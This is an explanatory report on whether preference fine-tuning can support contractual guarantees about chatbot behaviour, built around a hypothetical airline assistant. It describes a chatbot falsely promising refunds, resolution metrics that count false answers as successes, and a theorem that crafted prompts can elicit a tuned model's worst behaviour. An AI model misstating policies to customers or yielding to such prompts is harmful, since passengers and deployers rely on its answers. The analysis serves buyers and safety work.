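# Can preference fine-tuning support contractual guarantees about how an AI model behaves?

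## What businesses ask AI suppliers to promise

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, on comparisons between replies so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred kinds. Developers use it to make a model helpful, keep it on topic and teach it what to refuse. A behavioural guarantee is a binding promise about what a model will or will not say or do. Businesses that buy AI increasingly want such guarantees because they have to answer to their own customers for what the model writes. These guarantees are difficult to give because the training changes how likely each reply is, while buyers usually want assurance that certain replies will never appear.

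Most of these deals have two sides. The vendor supplies the model, and the deployer puts it in front of customers or staff.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the conversation so far. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Because of this random selection, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. An operator can make replies more repeatable by always taking the most likely token, but the replies can still be false, and a customer who words the question slightly differently changes the probabilities.

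After its first round of training, a language model can continue text of every kind, including text that confidently states a made-up refund policy. In preference fine-tuning, people or another model compare replies and pick the better one. Training then makes replies like the preferred ones more probable and replies like the rejected ones less probable. *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, an account of tuning for business use by the language model developer AI21, shows what companies want from this kind of work. AI21 wrote 60 rules of conduct for its Jamba 1.5 models. An outside firm, Haize Labs, then generated 1,000 prompts designed to break each rule, and AI21 used the good and bad replies for further training.

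### What buyers want in writing

Shelkey's *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), written from a lawyer's perspective, reports that two years earlier many technology contracts covered AI only in a generic disclaimer, if at all. Sophisticated buyers now push for performance warranties, accuracy thresholds, audit rights and a duty on the vendor to remedy inadequate outputs. *AI Insurance* (2026), from Armilla, which sells such insurance, goes further, claiming that the largest American companies already demand indemnities for wrong output, performance guarantees and proof of insurance as standard conditions. Shelkey's account is probably safer to rely on. It describes vendors resisting some of these terms and the balance shifting slowly, mainly in deals where AI does critical work. The big providers' standard terms still disclaim accuracy, according to the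 trade publication Reworked.

Three legal terms come up constantly. FindLaw defines a warranty as a contractual promise that the thing sold is as the seller represented it, with recourse for the buyer if it is not. The law can also imply an unwritten warranty, as Nolo's *Warranty* notes. A service level agreement, or SLA, sets a measurable level of service and the remedy for missing it. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, treats a service level as a mere target if nothing in particular happens when the provider misses it. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from stated events, often including claims by outsiders. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's incorrect fare advice; a vendor that had given an airline an indemnity for such errors would have to reimburse it.

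### An airline and four promises

A hypothetical airline's assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, about 23 a minute around the clock. That volume is plausible. Stripe, which handles billing for the customer-service assistant Fin, reports that Fin resolves more than a million conversations a week across all the companies that use it.

The airline never wants the assistant to state a refund right that the airline does not offer, or to pay such a refund. When its lawyers ask the vendor for "a guarantee" on these two points, they could mean any of four promises.

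| The promise | How it might read for the airline | What would show that the vendor can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure will never happen | "The assistant will not pay a refund that the fare rules do not allow." | An argument that covers every possible conversation |
| The failure will stay below a rate | "The assistant will state a non-existent refund right in at most 10 of every 1,000,000 conversations." | Measurement on conversations like the real ones |
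| The vendor will follow a process | "The vendor will tune the model on the refund policy and run 1,000 hostile prompts before each release." | Records of the work |
| The vendor will pay if it happens | "The vendor will reimburse each refund that the airline has to honour because of a false statement." | Money or insurance |

A promise of "never" is a hard guarantee that an event cannot happen under stated conditions, and one counterexample breaks it. A promise about a rate is a probabilistic guarantee. It usually comes with a confidence level, which expresses how strongly the evidence supports the claimed rate. Under the wording in the table, nine passengers could read about a nonexistent refund in a single month without the vendor breaking its promise.

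The process promise is the easiest to mistake for one of the others. AI21's procedure consists of 60,000 hostile prompts, and Haize Labs kept testing until no reply scored above 5 on a ten-point scale of violation. A vendor could promise to do the same, do it, and prove it with logs. The airline would then know how the assistant responded to 60,000 prompts written by testers, but not how often it misstates refund rights to passengers. If the assistant later misled a passenger, the vendor would not be in breach.

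A supplier can also promise money back without promising how its product will perform. Intercom, the company that sells Fin, offers new customers refunds of up to $1 million if they are not fully satisfied within 90 days. *What is the Fin Guarantee* requires at least 250 paid conversations, limits the refund to what the customer spent on Fin, and otherwise requires no justification. This is a real commitment, but it contains no claim about how Fin behaves. Intercom could honour it whether Fin is good or bad, and needs to know in advance only what the refunds might cost.

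A vendor can also sign a clause saying that a failure will never happen, even if the vendor has no way to prevent it. If the failure happens, the buyer sues or makes a claim and gets compensation. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, draws on experience with a database supplier that dropped support for a platform its customers relied on. The customers had contracts, but could only get compensation under them after the damage. An absolute promise with no technical basis is therefore, in practice, a promise to pay. That may be worth having, but it isn't evidence that the failure cannot occur.

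### What uptime contracts show

ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses*, a guide from a contract-software firm, says vendors typically decline to warrant accurate output because AI is inherently probabilistic. That is a good argument against promising that errors will never happen, but a poor one against promising how often they will happen, because cloud-computing companies routinely make promises about services that fail some of the time.

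The usual example is uptime, the share of time that a service works. Google's engineers say that 100% availability is impossible but that close to 100% is often readily achievable, and they advise against absolutes of any kind. Providers therefore promise a specific percentage. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises 99.99% for one version of a database and 99.999% for another.

AWS also makes such a promise for Bedrock, a service through which customers rent AI models. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets monthly uptime at 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes of complete outage in a 30-day month. AWS calculates uptime by dividing the month into five-minute intervals, finding the percentage of requests in each that did not return a "500" error code (the standard signal of a server failure), and averaging those percentages. An interval with no requests counts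 as 100%. If the average drops below 99.9%, the customer can claim a credit of 10% of that month's charges in the affected region. The credit rises to 25% below 99.0% and to 100% below 95.0%.

AWS promises only to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach 99.9%. If it falls short, the customer's sole remedy is normally a credit towards future bills, which the customer has to claim with logs of the errors. AWS also excludes outages caused by underlying software that makes a model crash repeatedly. Businesses routinely sign contracts like this, although a measured rate with a schedule of credits is far from a hard guarantee.

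It also doesn't cover what the models write. If the airline's assistant ran on Bedrock and told a passenger about a refund that didn't exist, the request would normally still count as a success towards the 99.9%, because the reply would arrive without an error code. In *Your Cloud AI SLA Tells You Less Than You Think*, Dawson (2026) warns buyers that cloud SLAs measure whether the service responds, and that the model's behaviour can drift without triggering an alarm.

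Uptime is easy to promise because both sides can define it in one line, software can measure it automatically, and the vendor can cap what a breach will cost. Randomness doesn't prevent any of this. Whether vendors can make similar promises about a model's behavior depends on how many of these conditions it meets.

### Does conduct meet the same conditions?

Buyers can define the behaviour they want guaranteed more easily than one might expect, provided their demands are modest. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI has a trust problem* (2026), an executive at Photoroom, which sells AI image tools, argues that vendors should guarantee outputs against pass-or-fail criteria that both sides agree in advance. On this view, a vendor can promise that a product photo will not change the product's colour, but cannot sensibly promise a pleasing lighting angle or general quality. Jouneaux and Cabot (2025),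 in *AgentSLA*, call service-level agreements (SLAs) for AI agents an open challenge, partly because there is no agreement on what quality means for an agent. They propose a quality model and a formal language for writing the terms.

The airline's forbidden statement is closer to the colour of the product, because a reply can usually be checked against the airline's written refund policy. Harder cases include "You may be able to get your money back" and a true sentence about the fare rules that leaves out the one exception that applies. The two sides would have to settle such cases in the contract with a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct behaviour. Writing one is tedious but routine work for lawyers.

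Correctness is harder to measure than uptime. A failed server returns an error code, but a false sentence about refunds looks just like a true one, so someone has to read the reply and check it against the policy. At two minutes each, reading all million conversations would take more than 33,000 hours a month, roughly the work of 200 full-time staff. Google's engineers consider correctness worth tracking but usually not a reliability team's responsibility, since it often depends on a system's data rather than its infrastructure.

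Vendors have got round this by measuring something easier. Alongside its money-back offer, Intercom runs a programme that pays $1 million if Fin resolves fewer than 65% of a customer's conversations. The customer needs more than 250,000 conversations a month, among other conditions, so the airline would qualify on volume. The 65% threshold leaves Intercom some room, since Fin's *Resolution Rate* page gives an average of 76% across all customers.

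But a conversation can count as resolved even if the answer was false. Intercom explains in a customer forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, that it bills a conversation as resolved when the user gets an answer and does not ask for further help. Its *Autonomous Resolution* page calls this a "soft" resolution and uses "hard" for one the customer confirms. A passenger told that a refund is on its way has an answer and no reason to ask for more help. If the guarantee counts resolutions the same way the bill does, making this statement, which the airline forbids, would raise the score.

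Some vendors use a second model to judge the outcome. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and has a language model decide whether the conversation counts as resolved. This method scales to a million conversations, but the judge can also be wrong. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* page acknowledges a conflict of interest when a vendor's own AI grades the work that the vendor bills for. An airline that wanted a rate for false refund statements would need a count that both sides trusted, and it couldn't get that count from error codes.

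The remaining condition is cost. An outage can cost a customer a great deal, but AWS can guarantee uptime cheaply because its contract caps credits at the month's charges. A vendor could write the same cap for a model's conduct, but buyers would have reason to find it inadequate. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways from the Contracting Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit* (2026) reports that lawyers at the roundtable negotiate service levels for accuracy but found that credits are often not a sufficient remedy. The cap also would not bind passengers, since they never signed the vendor's contract.

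Losses can also grow quickly. Suppose each false statement about a refund leads to a successful $400 claim. At 10 false statements a month, the airline loses $4,000, which is hardly enough to justify hiring a lawyer. If a faulty model update causes the same false statement to appear in 1% of a million monthly conversations, the airline loses $4 million that month, and it may not notice the error as readily as it would an outage. A vendor asked to cover all such losses without limit will object, with some justification, that the airline wrote the refund policy and chose where to use the assistant. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) argues that a vendor liable for every consequence becomes an insurer of decisions it cannot control, and recommends dividing liability according to who controlled the conduct that caused the loss.

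That advice is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a server. AWS excludes failures that result from the customer's own actions, which is reasonable and fairly narrow for an uptime guarantee. But every false statement a chatbot makes about refunds is a reply to something a passenger typed, so a similar exclusion for "user inputs" could remove everything the guarantee was meant to cover. With no exclusion, the vendor would be responsible even when users deliberately try to trick the chatbot.

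The forbidden payment is much easier to guarantee against than the forbidden statement. A payment has to go through the airline's own systems, where ordinary software can check it against the booking and the fare rules. Both sides can define an improper refund exactly, the ledger records every one, and the airline can limit how much the assistant may pay out in a day. So the airline should not ask for one guarantee that covers both. It already seems possible for a contract to treat improper payments much as it treats uptime, and perhaps more strictly. Before a contract could cover forbidden statements, the vendor would have to show that it knows how often the assistant makes them.

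## How preference fine-tuning changes what a model does

A vendor that tunes the airline's assistant on the refund policy starts with a model that can already hold a conversation, called the reference model. Usually, the vendor has first trained this model to imitate good example replies. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the vendor collects comparisons between replies, trains a second model to score replies, and then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the scoring model. Both methods have the same mathematical optimum, so we can calculate how many false refund statements would remain even if the tuning went perfectly.

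### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a passenger asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket because she is ill, and the airline's rules make no exception for illness. The reference model writes two replies, one explaining the rule and the other promising a refund. An annotator picks the better reply, and the vendor records the choice.

To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every reply y to a prompt x a score r(x,y), the reward. The chance that an annotator prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

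P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the better reply's chance to 73%, and a gap of 5 raises it to 99.3%, or about 148 choices of the better reply for every choice of the worse one.

Nobody can observe these scores directly, so the vendor trains a reward model to estimate them. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that the differences between its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

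### The objective and its optimum

The vendor then tunes the assistant to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the assistant close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving only a few high-scoring answers.

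Write π(y|x) for the probability that the assistant gives reply y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability in the reference model. For a single prompt, the vendor wants to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The logarithms, averaged over the assistant's replies, make up the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how much straying costs.

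The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) as β times the log of the ratio between the new distribution and the reference model, plus β · log Z(x). Substitute that into J(π), and the reference model cancels out:

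J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on what the assistant does. The second is never positive and is zero only when the assistant matches the new distribution exactly, so that distribution is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a version of this proof.

Perfect tuning multiplies the old probability of each reply by e raised to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Since e to any finite power is positive, a reply that was possible before tuning remains possible afterwards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reference model succeeds at a task with probability exactly 0 or exactly 1, tuning leaves that probability unchanged. So if the reference model had no chance of promising a false refund, the tuned assistant would have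 none either. But language models compute token probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The false promise is therefore possible from the start, and tuning can make it rarer but not impossible.

A small enough β would make the false promise as rare as anyone likes, but every β that a developer can actually use leaves it some probability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that as the penalty vanishes, the optimum becomes plain reward maximisation among the replies that the reference model can produce, which would eliminate any reply that scores below the best. With a very heavy penalty, the optimum is the reference model again. Usable values of β lie between these extremes.

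DPO aims at the same place by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the equation also works backwards: any tuned model implies a reward for each reply, equal to β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the prompt term drops out. The developer can then train the assistant directly on the comparisons by minimising

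−log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

where y_w is the reply the annotator preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This needs no separate reward model and no sampling of replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as RLHF on models with up to 6 billion parameters. For a contract, the choice between the two makes little difference in principle, because the optimum keeps the same tail of unwanted replies.

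### 137 failures a month

In this hypothetical example, the reference model would have a 2% chance of falsely promising a refund in each of the airline's conversations, an average of 20,000 failures a month. A correct reply earns 5 points more reward than a false promise, and β is 1.

The optimum multiplies the odds of the false promise by e^(−5), or about 0.0067, which lowers them from 0.0204 (0.02/0.98) to 0.0001375. Over 1,000,000 conversations a month, that leaves about 137 failures. At the $400 per claim assumed earlier, the airline's monthly losses fall from $8 million to about $55,000. But 137 failures would still far exceed the limit of 10 in the airline's draft contract, and would break a promise of "never".

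Reducing failures to 10 a month would take a reward gap of about 7.6, and reducing them to one would take about 9.9. Gaps this large are hard to learn from human comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 7.6 means annotators choose the false promise in only one of about 2,000 comparisons. If they choose it by mistake 1% of the time, the best-fitting gap is only 4.6, and roughly 206 failures a month remain. If they never choose it, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the actual gap depends largely on when the vendor stops training.

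Alternatively, the vendor could halve β. The odds would then shrink by e^(−10), leaving about one failure a month. But a lower β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model overrates one warm, sympathetic false promise by 3 points. That error makes the reply's odds about 20 times too high when β is 1 and about 400 times too high when β is 0.5. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The gap between tuning on the true reward and tuning on an estimate grows as the estimate gets worse and as the penalty gets weaker. Their results also support averaging several reward models, although the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many.

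One way developers move a model further from its original behavior is to tune it, make the result the new reference model, and tune again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, k rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. In its experiments, however, repeated rounds earned a much higher true reward than a single round with a lower β, which the formula cannot explain. The actual failure rate therefore depends on training details that the optimum does not reflect.

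Real training can also fall short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple compared several methods with the theoretical limit, using a safety task and a summarisation task. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, earned substantially less reward than the limit allows for the same distance from the reference model. Generating many replies and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to the limit, but each extra reply requires more computation.

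So 137 is only an illustration. A vendor can't forecast the actual number because it doesn't know the reward gap for a question that no passenger has asked yet. Ordinary tuning also gives no confidence level for its result, though variants such as HC-RLHF do.

### Always taking the likeliest word

An engineer at the airline might object that unlikely replies matter only because the software picks tokens at random. If it always picked the most likely token, a reply with a probability of 0.01% would never appear.

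For any one prompt this works, as long as the likeliest reply is correct. But a million conversations contain a great many different prompts, and for some of them the false promise may be the likeliest reply. Take the simplest case, in which the answer comes down to a single "yes" or "no", and keep the reward gap at 5 and β at 1:

| Chance of the false "yes" before tuning | Chance after perfect tuning | If the software always takes the likelier word |
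|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.014% | Always correct |
| 50% | 0.67% | Always correct |
| 99% | 40% | Always correct |
| 99.9% | 87% | Always false |

Prompts in the bottom row might involve an unusual fare class, or a passenger who confidently states the wrong rule. Suppose there are 100 such conversations a month. With random sampling, the tuned assistant would get about 87 of them wrong, on top of the 137 failures elsewhere. If it always chose the likelier word, it would avoid those 137 failures but get all 100 difficult conversations wrong. This may be a good trade, but the remaining failures would repeat exactly, so every passenger who sent the same message would get the same false promise.

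Many systems use a milder version, in which the software discards the least likely tokens and samples from the rest. This doesn't reliably prevent unlikely replies, because an unlikely reply doesn't have to contain an unlikely token. For example, a reply that depends on five successive choices, each with a probability of 46%, has a total probability of about 2%, but discarding rare tokens would not prevent it.

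### What annotators compare and what contracts forbid

A comparison ranks two replies without recording whether either would breach a contract. If both misstate the refund rules, the annotator still has to pick one, and training makes that reply more likely relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model, so the comparison can't show that both replies were unacceptable. A vendor can work around this by ensuring that each pair contains at least one correct reply, but then someone has to check the replies against the airline's policy, which general-purpose annotators have no particular reason to know.

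They may also have been looking for something else, such as warmth or thoroughness. The closest recent evidence on this is *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements. Park used 20 two-option business dilemmas to test how far organisations can move a commercial model away from the priorities its vendor trained into it. Comparing Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, Park found that the training made the model substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid, or more so. Another set of tasks showed that the training shifted how the model ranked the interests of different stakeholders.

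Park's results show that a customer cannot assume that instructions in a prompt will undo what the vendor's annotators rewarded. The dilemmas were about management decisions, so the results do not show that a vendor's preferences would override a refund policy. An airline that wants the model to follow its own terms should ask what the annotators compared and who instructed them.

The number of comparisons is also limited. An airline's fare rules cover more combinations of ticket, route and reason for a request than annotators will ever see, so the tuned model has to generalise to the rest. It may do so unevenly, even within one reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that supervised tuning and DPO mainly change the first few tokens of a reply and leave the probabilities of later tokens close to those of the original model.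 *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the same pattern to a training signal that weakens later in the reply.

If that held for refund advice, the assistant might start with the correct rule and add an exception that doesn't exist two sentences later. This is speculative because the research concerns safety training, such as teaching models to refuse harmful requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also cautions that the evidence for such shallow effects comes from selected models and settings.

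### When training makes the preferred reply less likely

DPO can make the preferred reply less likely. Its loss depends on how likely the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one, so the loss can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to replies that nobody compared.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and found that it can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. In one experiment, they trained small models to prefer one single-word answer over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" became more likely. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar lists.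 Making "Never" less likely therefore makes "No" less likely too, and the difference between their lists can point towards "Yes", which makes "Yes" more likely.

The same thing happened with whole replies. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of replies that each model had written itself. Llama's refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. In those pairs, the training in effect taught the model to prefer one refusal over another, as it had with "No" over "Never".

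An airline could easily make the mistake of training its assistant on pairs of nearly identical replies. If the assistant already answers most refund questions correctly, comparisons between its own replies will mostly pair one correct refusal with a slightly more polite one. Training on these pairs could make the assistant more likely to say "Yes, we can refund that", even though both replies in each pair are refusals.

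Later work has found the same basic pattern. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked 100 pairs of replies while training GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. The average log-probability of the preferred replies fell from −247.2 to −308.3, which makes a typical preferred reply more than 10^26 times less likely. The rejected replies fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the training succeeded by DPO's measure. The test was extreme, though, because it ran for 1,000 passes over the same 100 pairs.

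This can happen even though DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, because that optimum is defined over all possible replies, while a finite set of comparisons constrains only the replies in it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two models can improve equally on DPO's objective while shifting probability to quite different replies.

Displacement is often harmless. DPO has improved many models at following instructions, and the probability frequently moves to replies that mean the same as the preferred one. One remedy, from Razin and colleagues, is to score how similarly the model represents the two replies in each pair, then train only on the 5% of pairs whose replies are most distinct. This raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. A vendor that knows about displacement can probably avoid the worst of it, but a promise to "tune the model on the refund policy" wouldn't require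 the vendor to avoid it or even check for it.

### When the customer tunes the model again

Many vendors let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The airline might upload 5,000 past chats so that the assistant picks up its tone and terminology. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), the provider typically runs a light extra round of training on the customer's file without repeating the expensive RLHF step, implicitly assuming that the model will still refuse what it refused before.

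A model's safety training often survives further fine-tuning only in part. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier findings that even fine-tuning on innocuous, general-purpose data partly removes it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), also citing earlier research, adds that the effect depends on which harmless examples the customer chooses. Later training by professional developers carries a similar risk. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 openly available models from 13 families and concluded that further post-training, and training a model on another model's outputs, may systematically degrade safety.

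The derivation above describes the result of one round of training with one objective. A later round with a different objective has no term to protect that result unless the developer adds one. If the airline's old chats include agents making goodwill exceptions for upset passengers, training on those chats will make the model more likely to do the same, even if the vendor carefully trained it not to.

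These studies measure whether models refuse dangerous requests, and knowledge of a refund policy might survive further tuning better or worse than those refusals do. Either way, a vendor has good reason to limit any behavioural guarantee to the model as delivered, and the airline to finish tuning the model before testing it.

### A theorem about prompts

So far the prompts have come from ordinary passengers. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when someone chooses the prompt to make the model misbehave. The team came from the Hebrew University and AI21, the company that later wrote the 60 rules for Jamba.

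They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved source has a weight α, which is its share of the mixture before anyone has typed anything. Each sentence gets a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem then needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The two sources stay distinguishable: as text from the bad source accumulates, each further sentence still differs from what the good source would write by more than a fixed average amount, d, measured as a KL divergence.
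- After any prompt whatsoever, the bad source's average score is at most some negative number γ.

Under these assumptions, for any small ε, there is a prompt after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

sentences. In other words, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its worst part.

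The required prompt length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. Cutting α by a factor of e^5, the same factor as in the airline example, adds 5/d sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated d at between 5 and 20 for some behaviours of Llama models, so the cut would add between a quarter of a sentence and one sentence. They also found that d was about five times larger in a model after RLHF than in one without it. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out on purpose.

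The result still holds when standing instructions are placed before each conversation. Under some further assumptions, these instructions only lengthen the prompt needed to elicit the bad behaviour, roughly in proportion to their own length. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't help either, because after such a prompt the bad behaviour is what the model is most likely to produce.

How far this result applies to the airline's assistant depends on its assumptions. The first is mild, given what softmax does. The third is harder to satisfy. It is plausible for a hostile persona, which stays hostile whatever the user types. But a false statement about refunds may be an isolated error, and the model may have no part that gets refunds wrong after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is a modelling choice and that nobody can extract the bad source from a real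 model. Their experiments on Llama 2 used specially trained models as stand-ins, and the results followed the pattern the theory predicts.

The theorem also covers only whether there is a prompt that makes the model fail, not how often passengers would send one. A model could satisfy every assumption of the theorem and still fail in fewer than 10 of a million ordinary conversations. The theorem applies only to the model itself, so it does not rule out protection from software that checks a reply before the passenger sees it.

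Later theoretical work mostly agrees. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, model longer passages instead of single sentences and also conclude that nobody can fully prevent deliberate misuse of a tuned model. However, they assume that tuning leaves the harmful passages from earlier training in place, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, groups Wolf and colleagues' theorem with other attempts to establish whether safe alignment is mathematically possible, a question that testing cannot settle.

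A vendor relying on tuning alone therefore has no basis for promising that the assistant will never tell a passenger about a refund right that doesn't exist, whatever the passenger types. The vendor may be able to support a promise about ordinary passengers, because it can try to measure how often the assistant fails on their messages.

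## Fine-tuning methods that come with a confidence level

Since 2023, researchers have developed versions of preference fine-tuning that set an explicit limit on harm. One version, HC-RLHF, adds a confidence level to the claim that the model stays within the limit. Other researchers leave the tuned model unchanged and seek guarantees by using software to select or cut its replies.

### A separate score for harm

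In standard RLHF, a single reward covers everything annotators care about, so a reply that falsely promises a refund can still score well because it is warm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has annotators mark which reply in each pair is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The developer trains a reward model on the first set of labels and a cost model on the second, then tunes the assistant to maximize reward while keeping the cost model's average score at or below zero.

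This gives the vendor an explicit limit to adjust, but no probability that the finished model will respect it on new prompts.

### How HC-RLHF works

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, supplied that probability. Their method follows the Seldonian framework, a 2019 design for learning algorithms that must satisfy a constraint with a stated probability. The vendor chooses τ, the highest average cost it will accept, and δ, the risk it will accept of ending up with a model above τ. The procedure has four steps:

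1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set, and keep the safety set out of training.
2. Train a candidate model as in Safe RLHF, but require its average cost plus a margin to stay below τ. The margin is a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs, and it grows as δ shrinks.
3. Let the candidate answer the m prompts in the safety set, score the replies with the cost model, and compute an upper bound U = mean + t · s/√m. Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.28 when δ is 0.1 and m is large).
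4. Return the candidate if U is at most τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The second step includes a margin because a model tuned to just meet a limit on its training prompts will usually do slightly worse on new ones. Without the margin, many candidates would fail the test.

The guarantee is

Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where g = E[C(x,y)] − τ

C(x,y) is the cost model's score for reply y to prompt x, and E is the average over the prompt distribution and the model's own random replies. So g is the model's true average cost minus the limit. The proof is short: a model whose average is really above τ can pass only if U lands below that average, and the t-test allows this with probability at most δ. (The published pseudocode compares U with 0 instead of τ, which is the same test only when τ is 0.)

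The probability applies to the procedure as a whole. If δ is 0.1 and a vendor repeated the procedure many times with fresh data, at most 10% of runs would deliver a model above the limit. This doesn't mean that 90% of a model's replies are safe, and δ alone doesn't determine what share is.

The guarantee depends on the option to return nothing. "No Solution Found" counts as g = 0, so a procedure that never returned a model would always satisfy the guarantee. A vendor facing a deadline may be tempted to keep trying until a model passes. If it tests seven unsafe candidates, each on fresh data and each with a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 52%. A contract that relies on HC-RLHF should therefore limit the number of attempts, or count all of them towards a single δ.

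### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues tuned three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with a dataset of 1,000 examples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset.

Zero failures in 30 trials shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. The trials also resampled their data from a common pool, so they did not use 30 independent collections of prompts. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch a bad one.

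A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72,000 training examples and a safety set of 4,000. In a single run at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The extra caution did not seem to make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's reply more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

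### Ten thousand failures and a passing grade

The airline cares about how many passengers read a false promise, but g measures the average cost. Suppose the cost model scores every correct reply about refunds at −4 and every false promise at +20, and the vendor sets τ at 0. If 1% of replies are false promises, the average cost is 0.99 × (−4) + 0.01 × 20 = −3.76. With a safety set of 4,000, U would be about −3.71, so the model would pass easily.

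| Share of replies that are false promises | False promises per million conversations | Average cost | Within the limit of 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | −3.99976 | Yes |
| 1% | 10,000 | −3.76 | Yes |
| 10% | 100,000 | −1.6 | Yes |
| 20% | 200,000 | +0.8 | No |

Lowering τ helps only up to a point. To allow no more than 10 false promises per million replies, the vendor would have to set τ at −3.99976. A shift of 0.001 in how the cost model scores ordinary correct replies would then have the same effect as 42 false promises per million.

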